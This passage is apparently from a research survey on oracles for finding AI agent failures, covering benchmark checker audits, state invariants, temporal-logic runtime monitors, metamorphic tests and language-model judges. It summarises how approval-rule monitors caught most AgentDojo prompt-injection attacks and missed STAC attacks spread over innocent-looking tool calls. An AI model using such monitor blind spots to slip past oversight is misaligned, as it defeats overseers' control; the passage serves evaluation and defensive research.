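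Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, state a similar condition formally. Their pipeline takes a task an agent has solved and changes the environment so that the old method no longer works, for instance by making a folder read-only. Let S be the original reference solution, S′ an adapted one, E′ the changed environment and G the checker. The pipeline keeps the change only if

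G(S′, E′) = 1 and G(S, E′) = 0

The first condition shows that a solution exists, and the second shows that the change matters. A strong model must then solve the new task at least once. The average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one of the three resulting task sets. The pipeline leaves the checker unchanged, which works for a read-only folder but would not work for the keyboard task, where the answer changes too. Requiring a model to solve each task also discards solvable tasks that are too hard for that model, which might be worth keeping in a failure search.

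Even when an expectation is correct, people can disagree about whether the agent is at fault. In a clinic-booking task, Kadu and colleagues changed the location of an appointment after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 runs without notice of the change and in 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the new location. The instructions did not tell the agent to check again. The insurance task did refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, and the same model succeeded in all 10 runs of that task without a notice.

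### Control runs

Huang and colleagues use two control runs, one that does nothing and one that runs the reference solution. These can catch many bad checkers before a search begins. In *RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of robot puzzles, each reference solution scores 1 and an agent that does nothing scores 0. The do-nothing control would have immediately shown that an agent can score 38% on τ-bench without doing anything. Tasks that the agent should refuse need an extra requirement, such as telling the customer why, because otherwise doing nothing scores the same as refusing.

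The reference solution is the one solution a strict checker is sure to accept, so the reference control shows that the task is solvable but not whether the checker accepts other correct solutions. It also doesn't show whether the reference solution does what the customer asked. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers to τ-bench-style tasks, the developers replayed the reference solutions to validate them and also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, finding 101 that needed correction.

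### Chen's audit of τ-bench

Chen tested a checker as if it were any other program. The audit consists of eight checks. Five are invariants, which must hold for every task:

- Calling the checker must not change the state it grades.
- Two calls on the same run must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The verdict must not depend on the order in which the checker grades runs.
- If the checker hits an error, it must restore the state and report the error.
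- After the session ends, the environment must still hold the state the agent left.

The other three are controls with known answers. A run that does nothing must fail, and so must a run that states the required outputs without making the required changes. The reference solution must pass, and so must a reply that uses an accepted alternative spelling.

To find out whether these checks work, Chen planted defects in the checker. They fell into seven classes:

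- It changes the database and never restores it.
- It restores the database only if no error occurs.
- It restores the database but not the list of recorded actions.
- Its verdict depends on which runs it graded earlier.
- It always passes.
- It ignores the database.
- It matches strings without allowing for differences in form.

Chen wrote 21 variants of these defects and planted each in the retail and airline parts of τ-bench and in a synthetic domain. Of the 63 combinations, 57 behaved measurably differently from the correct checker. The audit detected 54 of these and did not flag the correct checker. The three misses were the same variant in each domain, a checker that suppresses its own errors. The error-handling check can assess the response to an error only if the error surfaces, so it recorded these cases as "not applicable".

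The real defect belonged to the first class. τ-bench's reward function does not restore the database after working out the expected result. The value it returns is correct, and the benchmark's runner uses that value without reading the database again, so the benchmark's scores were unaffected. Chen's own evaluation software, however, scored each run separately after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution's result, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

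The model provider offers no way to reproduce runs exactly, so Chen replayed the recorded tool calls from the 4,320 affected runs on a clean database and graded the results. All 33,402 tool outputs matched the originals character for character. The correction lowered success from 94.3% to 65.5% and raised the number of failures from 247 to 1,491. None of the original failures became a pass, so measured against the corrected verdicts, the faulty setup had perfect precision in detecting failures but a sensitivity of only 17%.

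The missed failures were not spread evenly among the four agents, each of which had 1,080 runs:

| Agent | Failures recorded | Failures after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22 | 385 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 25 | 290 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 44 | 303 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 156 | 513 |

Before the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the fewest recorded failures, though its lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful. After the correction, it was clearly behind both Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max, whose results were too close to rank. Grading each finished run twice would have revealed the problem, as would checking that the database still held the agent's result after the session.

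### Audits across benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, which means that a pass may not indicate success at the task. Seven had flaws in task validity, which means that an agent may succeed without the ability being tested. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. These counts show that flaws are common, but they are a poor guide to how many verdicts are wrong, because a single flaw can affect one task or a third of them.

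Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts read complete trajectories from four tool-use benchmarks and compare their own verdicts with the official ones. The experts disagreed with 92 of the 496 official verdicts, or 18.5%. On the two benchmarks that rely mainly on programmed checks, they disagreed with 51 of 312. Of the 11 errors in the retail part of τ²-bench, eight were successes marked as failures and three were failures marked as successes.

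The same researchers then built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks the environment's state with programs and uses a language-model judge only for qualities such as tone. Experts agreed with 95.5% of its 420 verdicts. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark had reported a failure where the experts saw a success. It reported only 74 failures, so about a quarter of them were false, including 6 of the 12 for GPT-4o-mini.

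### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

The longest series of audits concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Before the release, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, partly to remove those with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

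In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out, as in one task where the tests cover three bugs and the description covers only one.

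OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It also found that some of the tasks were in leading models' training data. A model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements the description omits, so it may pass the tests when an equally capable model that hasn't memorized the fix fails.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those a strong model often failed. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. But a failure search selects tasks in much the same way, so 59.4% may be the better estimate of the share of flawed tasks among those it would collect.

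*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) supports this with an audit of all 500 tasks. Two language models read each task's description and tests and assessed whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. In one flagged task, the description requires that a date form not crash when someone enters a very large year, but only the exact output "0-0-0" passes the test. The procedure flagged 89% of tasks that earlier human audits had found too strict and 4% of tasks known to be fine. It flagged 23% of the whole benchmark. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The procedure flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 solved.

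To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept the reference patch. Of the failed patches, 61% now passed. Some of these may still be wrong, because looser tests can also accept more incorrect patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. They therefore treat 61% as an upper limit on the share of failed patches that strict tests wrongly rejected.

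The tests also miss failures. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed, so a patch can break something else without being caught. Estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong depend on the method:

- *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. On those tasks, 92 of 584 accepted patches (15.7%) were wrong.
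- SWE-ABS, a system that writes harder tests, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches (19.8%), according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).
- *SWE-Proof* (2026) looked for any test that an accepted patch fails and the reference patch passes, and found one for 26.8% of accepted patches. Such a test proves a difference from the reference patch, which is not always an error.

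Making tests harder can create new false failures. Before running its evaluation, SWE-ABS inspected its added tests and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required behavior specific to the reference patch. It revised or removed those tests.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Aggarwal and Hu's procedure flags 35% of the tasks as too strict, although they could not measure its false-flag rate on this benchmark. Other researchers have since released a version of the benchmark with 102 revised tasks.

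### What an audit can show about an unknown defect

An audit can prove that a defect exists, but when it finds none, the conclusion depends on which defects it could have found. Chen reports that 54 of 57 planted defects were detected, but treats this result as specific to those defects, all of which Chen wrote, and not as a detection rate for unknown ones. Kadu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of defects can matter. Their system rejected all 26 corrupted records in a set created using its written rules as a guide, but only 25 of 39 in an externally generated set.

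Some audits also work only on certain benchmarks. Chen tried the same method on a second agent framework but could not get a detection rate, because outside software could not reconstruct the correct final state from the framework's logs.

Automated auditors make it affordable to check more benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that has examined 168 benchmarks for problems in their instructions, environments and grading. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex tasks with five models costs under $15, and it reports defects in two benchmarks that people had already reviewed. Experts still have to confirm the findings, and an auditor can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite a test in which counting every flag on a faulty task as a detection overstated the auditors' success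 by up to 54 percentage points.

Checking a random sample of verdicts can put an upper limit on the checker's error rate, including errors from defects nobody has thought of. If experts check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, as long as the experts would recognize a mistake. This limit applies only to the candidates they sampled from, so a search that moves on to new kinds of candidate, or edits the environment in new ways, needs a new sample.

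## State invariants and property specifications

State invariants and property specifications check each run against a general rule, for example that a shop never refunds more than the customer paid. Unlike a task checker, they don't need an expected answer for each task, which a search can make wrong by editing the environment. One rule can apply to thousands of generated tasks. However, each rule detects only one kind of failure, and a badly stated rule flags correct runs as failures.

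### State invariants

To write the refund rule as an invariant, which must hold in every state of the environment, let P(o, s) be the total a customer has paid for order o by state s, and R(o, s) the total refunded. Then

R(o, s) ≤ P(o, s) for every order o and every state s

Suppose an invariant requires that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. A customer pays $80 for a keyboard. The agent refunds $30 because the case is scratched, then another $80 when she returns it. The first refund satisfies the invariant, and the second breaks it by bringing the total to $110. The search can change the price or the customer's request without updating the invariant. But if the agent refunds $80 to a customer who was owed $30, the invariant holds and the oracle misses the failure.

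A database can enforce such conditions itself. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) recommends this because agents increasingly write to databases directly, often with code they generate for one task and then discard. A failure search would then also need a record of rejected writes, because if the database blocks the second refund, every stored state satisfies the invariant even though the agent tried to overpay. Invariants can also test an oracle, as in Chen's audit of τ-bench.

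### Properties of a trajectory

If an agent deletes the right file without asking first, the folder still ends up in the right state. A property specification can catch this failure because it covers the order of events. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a version that adds variables, past events and time limits. In their notation, "no deletion without an earlier confirmation" becomes

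□ ∀x (delete(x) → ◆ confirm(x))

The symbol □ means "at every step" and ◆ means "at this step or an earlier one". The formula therefore requires that whenever the agent deletes a file x, the user has already confirmed the deletion of x. Here is the evaluation on a short trajectory:

| Step | Event | Has the user confirmed draft.txt? | Has the user confirmed notes.txt? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
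| 1 | Agent lists the folder | No | No | Holds |
| 2 | User confirms deleting draft.txt | Yes | No | Holds |
| 3 | Agent deletes draft.txt | Yes | No | Holds |
| 4 | Agent deletes notes.txt | Yes | No | Violated |

Without the variable x, the confirmation in step 2 would cover both deletions and the run would pass. The general-purpose rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested have this weakness. They identify the run but not the file, so one approval covers any later deletion.

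A runtime monitor is a program that reads events one at a time and updates the verdict. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) explains that each formula in the basic logic translates into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. For one file, the monitor needs three states: unconfirmed, confirmed and violated. A deletion moves it from unconfirmed to violated, and no later event can change that state. *PrefixGuard* (2026) uses the standard term "bad prefix" for the beginning of a run that already breaks a rule, whatever happens next. The four steps in the table form a bad prefix, so a search could stop there without executing the rest of the run.

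Other rules can only be checked on a complete run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation. No partial run can violate this rule, because the agent may still cite something later. If the failure search cuts the agent off at a step limit, the check may flag a missing citation that the agent was about to add.

Rules can also include time limits. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' examples, an agent may export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. The same export passes 12 hours after consent and fails after 48. They wrote the logs for this test themselves because none of the three benchmarks they used recorded times.

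### Using violations as a fitness score

A set of rules can also provide the graded score that guides a search. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and define compliance as

C = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If three rules have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a run that violates only the rule with weight 2 scores 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Elkoussy and Perez use the score as a reward for training agents to follow procedures, whereas a failure search would try to lower it.

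The weights in a compliance score determine which failures a search guided by it finds. In Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark of synthetic arithmetic tasks, about 73% of the weight falls on the order and number of tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of these tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls, and its compliance score was 0.74. Qwen3-Next-80B answered only 43% correctly but scored 0.87. A search guided by this score would favor runs that reached a correct answer through the wrong sequence of calls. Those are real failures only if the procedure itself matters, as it does when a medical agent must check for drug interactions before recommending a treatment.

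For an invariant, the score can be the smallest margin during the run. In the keyboard example, the margin is payments minus refunds, which falls from $80 to $50 and then to −$30. The search can favor runs with small margins before it has found any violation. But a correct full refund leaves a margin of zero, so the search also favors runs with correct refunds.

### Measured false alarms

Kekatos and colleagues tested five rules that require approval before an agent deletes data, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes settings. They applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text the agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 runs without an attack. At these rates, if successful attacks made up 1% of a search's candidates and the rest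 were attack-free, about 2% of the flagged runs would be successful attacks.

The main cause was that the user never gets a chance to approve an action, because each AgentDojo run has a single user message, which states the task. The rules therefore flagged every action of a listed type. In the banking tasks, where ordinary requests also involve payments, they flagged 79.2% of the attack-free runs. Approval rules would work better on τ-bench, where 52.5% of 1,980 recorded trajectories contain the user's explicit permission before the agent changes any data.

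A more specific rule flags a transfer only if the recipient does not appear in the account data the agent has already read. This rule raised false alarms in 6 of 25 attack-free banking runs (24%), compared with 11 (44%) for a rule that flags every transfer. It also detected fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%.

The program that translates raw tool calls into events such as "approval" is also part of the oracle. Kekatos and colleagues' first version treated the text "ack" as a sign of approval, but it also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection across AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

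*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that intervene while an agent is running. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, ask the user. A failure search could use the trigger and check as its oracle and omit the enforcement action.

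In a test of agents instructed to run risky code, Wang and colleagues' rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers inspected them and judged 58, or 17%, harmless. The harmless programs were exactly those flagged in four of the 25 risk categories. Inspecting a few flags from each rule would probably have exposed these systematic errors.

### Partial coverage, empty passes and misstated rules

A set of rules misses failures that its writers did not anticipate. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their five rules on STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks that spread the harm over several innocent-looking tool calls. In 136 of these attacks, the final harmful action fell outside all five rules. Coverage was worse on R-Judge, a set of labeled agent records in which many unsafe runs involve harmful content such as misinformation. The rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones.

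A rule of the form "if A happens, then B must hold" also passes if A never happens. AgentDojo has no tools for disabling a protection, so every run passed the rule about disabling protections without testing it. Elkoussy and Perez found a subtler problem with their rule that every identifier, file path and number in an answer must appear in some tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from evidence it had retrieved, the share of runs that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. The share that passed and were correct rose only from 0% to 3.4%, because most of the additional passes were refusals.

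*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses failed runs and attaches a condition, called a guard, to each rule. If the guard is false, the rule does not apply, and the result is "skip" instead of "pass". A search that counted skips could report how many runs tested each rule.

AgentRx uses a language model to write rules from the tool descriptions, any available policy and the trajectory so far. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, but a generated rule that counted the options in the tool's output gave a different number. A judge then uses the list of violations to find the step at which the run became unrecoverable. With the list, the judge found the exact step in 42.7% of τ-bench runs, up from 29.9% without it. Some violations misled the judge, though. In one case, a database query failed because a server was unreachable,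 but most of the listed violations concerned the query itself.

Rules can also misstate what their author wanted. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to turn safety guidelines into rules. It turned a guideline against pouring liquids in ways that cause damage into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. This ban would create false failures. The model also wrote a rule for a traffic law that limits speed in fog and rain, but the rule applied only to the fast lane and would miss speeding in the other lanes. A monitor would apply both rules exactly as written, so finding these mistakes requires examples whose correct verdict is already known.

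### Comparing two related runs

A metamorphic relation is a condition that must hold between two or more related runs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a necessary property of the program, so a violation always indicates an error. For example, a user asks an agent to add up the invoices in a folder that also contains a holiday photo. The search runs the agent, renames the photo and runs the agent again. The total must stay the same. If it changes, at least one answer is wrong, and the oracle can report a failure without having the correct total. It misses the failure if both runs return the same wrong total.

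*ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final states of two agent runs instead of the wording of the replies. If two descriptions of a meeting should lead to the same booking, the agent may take different steps and phrase its confirmation differently, as long as the bookings match.

A relation produces a false failure when it does not hold. Suppose the user instead asks the agent to archive the first file in alphabetical order. Renaming the photo from "zoo.jpg" to "beach.jpg" could make it the first file, which would change the correct outcome. Whether a file is irrelevant depends on the task, so a search that generates tasks automatically has to check this for each task.

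Requiring identical outcomes can also be too strict. If a customer has no preference between two evening flights and the agent picks each half the time, two runs of the same request will differ half the time. The relation should require only an evening flight at the right price. Running the unchanged task twice can reveal this problem before a difference is wrongly attributed to the edit.

Metamorphic testing scales easily because it needs no labeled answers. In *LLMORPH*, Cho and Ruberto (2026) applied 36 relations to three language models in more than 561,000 test executions. But *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a high rate of false failures. In question answering, 31% of the false failures came from the measure used to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. The study also repeated 99,099 failed comparisons until each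 had run ten times. On average, 21% of the true failures and 23% of the false ones recurred in all ten runs, so consistency did not distinguish the two.

### When a tool returns false information

A rule such as "the agent must not tell a customer something false" is harder to apply when a tool gave the agent the false information. He et al. built SSCBench to study this case. They planted faults in the retail and airline environments of τ-bench and ran five models, producing 1,191 faulted runs. They gave a model a faulted task only if it had first solved the same task without the fault.

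Each case has a fault contract, which specifies the false statement, the fact it concerns and the observations that would refute it. The benchmark has 30 cases for each of four faults:

- A reservation shows a return date that is too early.
- A reservation shows the wrong type of payment.
- An order shows a different product option from the one the customer bought.
- The booking tool reports a successful change but leaves the reservation as it was.

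For an observation to count as valid counterevidence, it must meet five conditions. For the failed booking change, they work as follows:

- **Authority:** the source is at least as authoritative as the tool's success message. The stored reservation qualifies.
- **Entity:** the observation concerns the same reservation, not another one.
- **Scope:** it shows the reservation after the attempted change, and no later change has overwritten the result.
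- **Independence:** the planted fault did not alter the information to match the false statement.
- **Sufficiency:** together with what the agent can already know about the task and tools, it contradicts the false statement.

Information related to a false record does not always refute it. In the case of the wrong product option, a catalog page lists the valid options, but it refutes the order record only once the agent can tell which one the customer bought. The agent's own statements never count as counterevidence. He and colleagues also accepted a case only if they could show a permitted sequence of steps that would reveal the counterevidence before the agent used the false information.

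The timing rule compares two steps. T_E is the step when the last necessary piece of counterevidence reaches the agent. T_S is the first step after the fault when the agent uses the affected fact in a message or action, whether correctly or not. Looking up the fact does not count as using it. The evidence is timely if T_E < T_S, late if it arrives after T_S, and absent if it never arrives. A run "adopts" the fault if the agent treats the false information as true at least once.

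For the failed booking change, the main analysis covers 141 runs, one for each model and case:

| Claim | Runs that support it |
|---|---|
| The agent adopted the fault | 101 |
| It adopted the fault, and counterevidence appeared at some point | 44 |
| It adopted the fault, and counterevidence appeared before first use | 17 |

The agent adopted the false information in 101 runs. Evidence against it appeared in 44 of these, but in 27 of the 44 it came only after the agent had first used the information. In the other 57 runs, no such evidence appeared. A search could report all 101 runs as cases in which false information spread, but only 17 as cases in which the agent relied on it despite earlier evidence. If the agent's job included checking the information, all 101 runs are failures, but a failure to check needs a different fix from a failure to heed evidence.

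The distinction also affects how the models compare. DeepSeek-v4-pro and gpt-5.6-terra adopted this fault in every run. DeepSeek-v4-pro never received counterevidence, while gpt-5.6-terra usually received it too late. By contrast, gpt-5.6-luna received the unchanged reservation before first use in all 29 runs and adopted the fault in only one.

Small edits to the environment can change these results. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of adopting runs rose from 76 to 115, which was every run they compared, and the number with timely evidence fell from 54 to zero. A failure search with this edit would find many more adopting runs, but none would show an agent ignoring earlier evidence.

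An oracle that checks only the last message would miss some of these failures. Of the 27 agents that received late evidence, 26 no longer endorsed the false statement at the end, but they had already misled the customer, and a later correction does not undo an action already taken.

He and colleagues then tested whether automated methods could recover these events. Human reviewers labeled 120 faulted runs, and 40 runs without faults served as controls. The methods included a language-model judge that received the fault contract, a version of AgentRx adapted to the benchmark, and state invariants learned from correct databases:

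| Measure | Judge with contract | Adapted AgentRx | Learned invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for adoption | 81% | 82% | 72% |
| Sensitivity for adoption | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| Found the exact step of first reliance on the fault | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Flagged runs with a fault that the agent did not adopt | 16 of 20 | 16 of 30 | 29 of 32 |
| Flagged runs without a fault | 5 of 32 | 8 of 39 | 0 of 40 |

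The learned invariants flagged almost every faulted run, whether or not the agent adopted the false information, so they were detecting the planted fault rather than the agent's mistake. A search that plants faults and uses such invariants as its oracle would report as failures many runs in which the agent had handled the fault correctly. The precision figures also depend on the sample, in which most agents had adopted the false information.

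SSCBench's own analysis, which applies each fault contract to the full record of the run, did better on timing. In 66 of 70 applicable runs, it agreed with the human reviewers on whether evidence was timely, late or absent. In the 79 runs where both identified a first reliance on the fault, they chose the same step 75 times. The adapted AgentRx detected 93% of adoptions when the trajectory contained timely counterevidence and 90% when the counterevidence was late, but only 9% when there was none.

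## Language-model judges compared with human labels

A language-model judge can assess a run without a stored answer or a formal rule, so it can catch failures that nobody described in advance. Its error rate depends heavily on the task and the information it is given. On phone tasks, the best of 30 judges matched human labels on 91% of runs. But when three recent models judged code patches without running them, each accepted at least 40% of a typical agent's faulty patches.

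### What a judge reads and returns

A judge's prompt contains the task, some record of the run, a rubric and an answer format. Judges differ most in how much of the run they receive. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares three designs of judge for agents that use websites. One receives the agent's stated reasoning and actions, along with a screenshot or a caption of the final page. Another receives a second model's summary of how the page changed at each step. The third, the paper's own simplified judge, receives the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels.

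The rubric defines what counts as success. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple rubric for agents that operate phones. Under it, the judge looks at the outcome and not the path, accepts a task completed midway unless later actions undo it, and ignores mistakes the agent corrected. Some runs that pass under this rubric would fail under one that required every step of a company's procedure.

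A judge's verdict can be binary or graded. The judge that reads summaries rates each run from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success. A search can also minimize a graded rating, as in STELLAR. A binary verdict with a stated confidence can be converted into a graded score. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) converts "completed, confidence 0.8" into a failure score of 0.2 and "not completed, confidence 0.8" into a failure score of 0.8.

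### Measuring agreement with labels

Suppose people label 100 runs and find 5 failures. A judge that passes every run agrees with them 95% of the time and detects nothing. A second judge flags 4 of the 5 failures and 10 of the 95 correct runs, so it agrees with them only 89% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, puts the two in the right order:

balanced accuracy = (Se + Sp) / 2

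The first judge scores (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, the same as guessing. The second scores (80% + 89.5%)/2, or about 85%. Balanced accuracy ignores the base rate, so the second judge gets this score even though only 4 of its 14 flags are real failures.

For graded scores, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen correct run, with ties counting as half. If two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a run a failure, so a judge with a high AUROC can still make many errors if the threshold is badly chosen.

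Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement (pₒ) for the agreement expected by chance (pₑ):

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people label 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. The two labelers agreed on 72 (90%), but defects were so rare that chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, so kappa was 0.61. Together they flagged 16 conversations, but both flagged only 8 of those. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard as well, and a judge that disagrees with them is sometimes right.

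### From AgentRewardBench to newer judges

Lù and colleagues published the first benchmark of judges for web agents. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs by four agents, and they agreed 89.3% of the time on a subset with two labels per run. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, with success as the positive class, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures. The best judge, which used GPT-4o and read the accessibility tree, also flagged 17% of the successful runs as failures.

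The websites' rule-based checkers had the opposite weakness. Only 16% of the runs they passed were failures, but they flagged 44% of the successful runs as failures. One checker accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected an answer that gave the park's name in a full sentence. A failure search using these checkers would collect about 2.6 times as many false failures from the same successful runs as one using the GPT-4o judge.

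Some later judges agree with people much more closely. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports kappas of 0.64 and 0.58 on two sets of runs. On the same sets, an earlier judge called WebJudge reached 0.44 and 0.26, and the WebVoyager benchmark's judge reached 0.31 and 0.13.

Newer models aren't necessarily good judges. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) asked three models whether patches from 35 coding agents fixed 250 SWE-bench issues. The models read the issue and the patch, and the benchmark's tests supplied the labels. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66% of the patches that failed the tests, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. But GPT-6 Sol also rejected 22% of the patches that passed, compared with 13% for GPT-5 mini and 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

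Since SWE-bench's tests are sometimes too strict, a few of these missed failures may be correct patches. Li used another model, with access to the developers' own fix, to review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. Its verdict differed from the test result for 41 of them. Adjusting for such disagreements lowered the average rate of missed failures by only two to four percentage points.

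### Thirty judges for phone tasks

Wang, Gu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of judge designs. They ran four agents on tasks from six benchmarks, covering 68 Android apps, and collected 931 runs. Two to four graduate students labeled each run and discussed any disagreements. Before discussion, pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. The final labels contain 492 successes and 439 failures.

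The researchers combined six judging methods with five language models, which gave 30 judges with accuracies from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge paired Gemini 3 Flash with the researchers' own simple method, which shows the model each action and up to 48 screenshots. That method was also the most accurate with two of the other four models. More elaborate methods, such as one that splits the task into subgoals and checks each separately, did not consistently do better.

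More accurate judges also produced agent rankings closer to those from human labels. For each judge, the researchers ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate and compared the result with the human-label ranking. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the best judge and 0.69 for the worst, and some judges placed an agent as many as 13 places from its human-label rank. Across the 30 judges, accuracy correlated with ranking quality at 0.89. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that the choice of judge can also change which agent ranks first. On AgentRewardBench, expert labels put Claude first, while labels from a GPT-4o mini judge put GPT-4o first.

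In a further experiment, Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a phone agent with verdicts from different sources as its reward. They measured success with the rule-based checker of AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on AndroidWorld runs | Agent's best success rate, easy tasks | Agent's best success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
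| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The rule-based checker had an advantage because it also did the final grading. The last two judges were equally accurate, but the Qwen judge passed more failed runs, so training with it rewarded more mistakes. That may explain the gap between the agents trained with these two judges, but the evidence is weak because both agents solved 25.9% of all tasks at the end of training.

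### The direction of the errors

A judge can rank agents well and still be a poor oracle for a failure search. The next table shows how often three of the 30 judges make each of the two kinds of error, calculated from the published results. The last column gives the precision each judge would have in a search where the agent fails on 1% of candidates, if its error rates stayed the same.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Failures missed | Correct runs flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate |
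|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method with Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5% | 15% | 4% | 19% |
| SPA-Bench method with Qwen2.5-VL | 79.0% | 40% | 2% | 25% |
| A3 subgoal method with GPT-5-mini | 78.9% | 6% | 36% | 3% |

The last two judges have almost the same balanced accuracy, and both rank agents well, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.90. But in a search of 10,000 candidates with 100 real failures, the SPA-Bench judge would report about 60 real failures and 180 false ones, while the A3 judge would report 94 real failures and nearly 3,600 false ones. The most accurate judge has a precision between these two. When failures are rare, a judge's false-failure rate is therefore more informative than its accuracy.

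Whether judges mostly report false failures or miss real ones also depends on the underlying model. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. They found 48 with GPT-5-mini, 30 of them false failures, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of them missed failures. Only 22 runs appeared in both sets. Combining methods that use the same model would not correct most of these errors, and adding other models may not help much either. In *GAUGE* (2026), which tests judges on pairs of nearly equal agents, averaging four judges produced the same 31% error rate as the best one alone.

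The shared false failures often came from the judge relying on the last screenshot. If the agent finished the task midway and then opened another page, the last screenshot showed no sign of success. In other runs, the agent changed a setting that no screenshot showed. With Qwen2.5-VL, the most common causes of the shared missed failures were ignoring a condition in the request, such as that the parking lot be the nearest one, and accepting a partly completed task.

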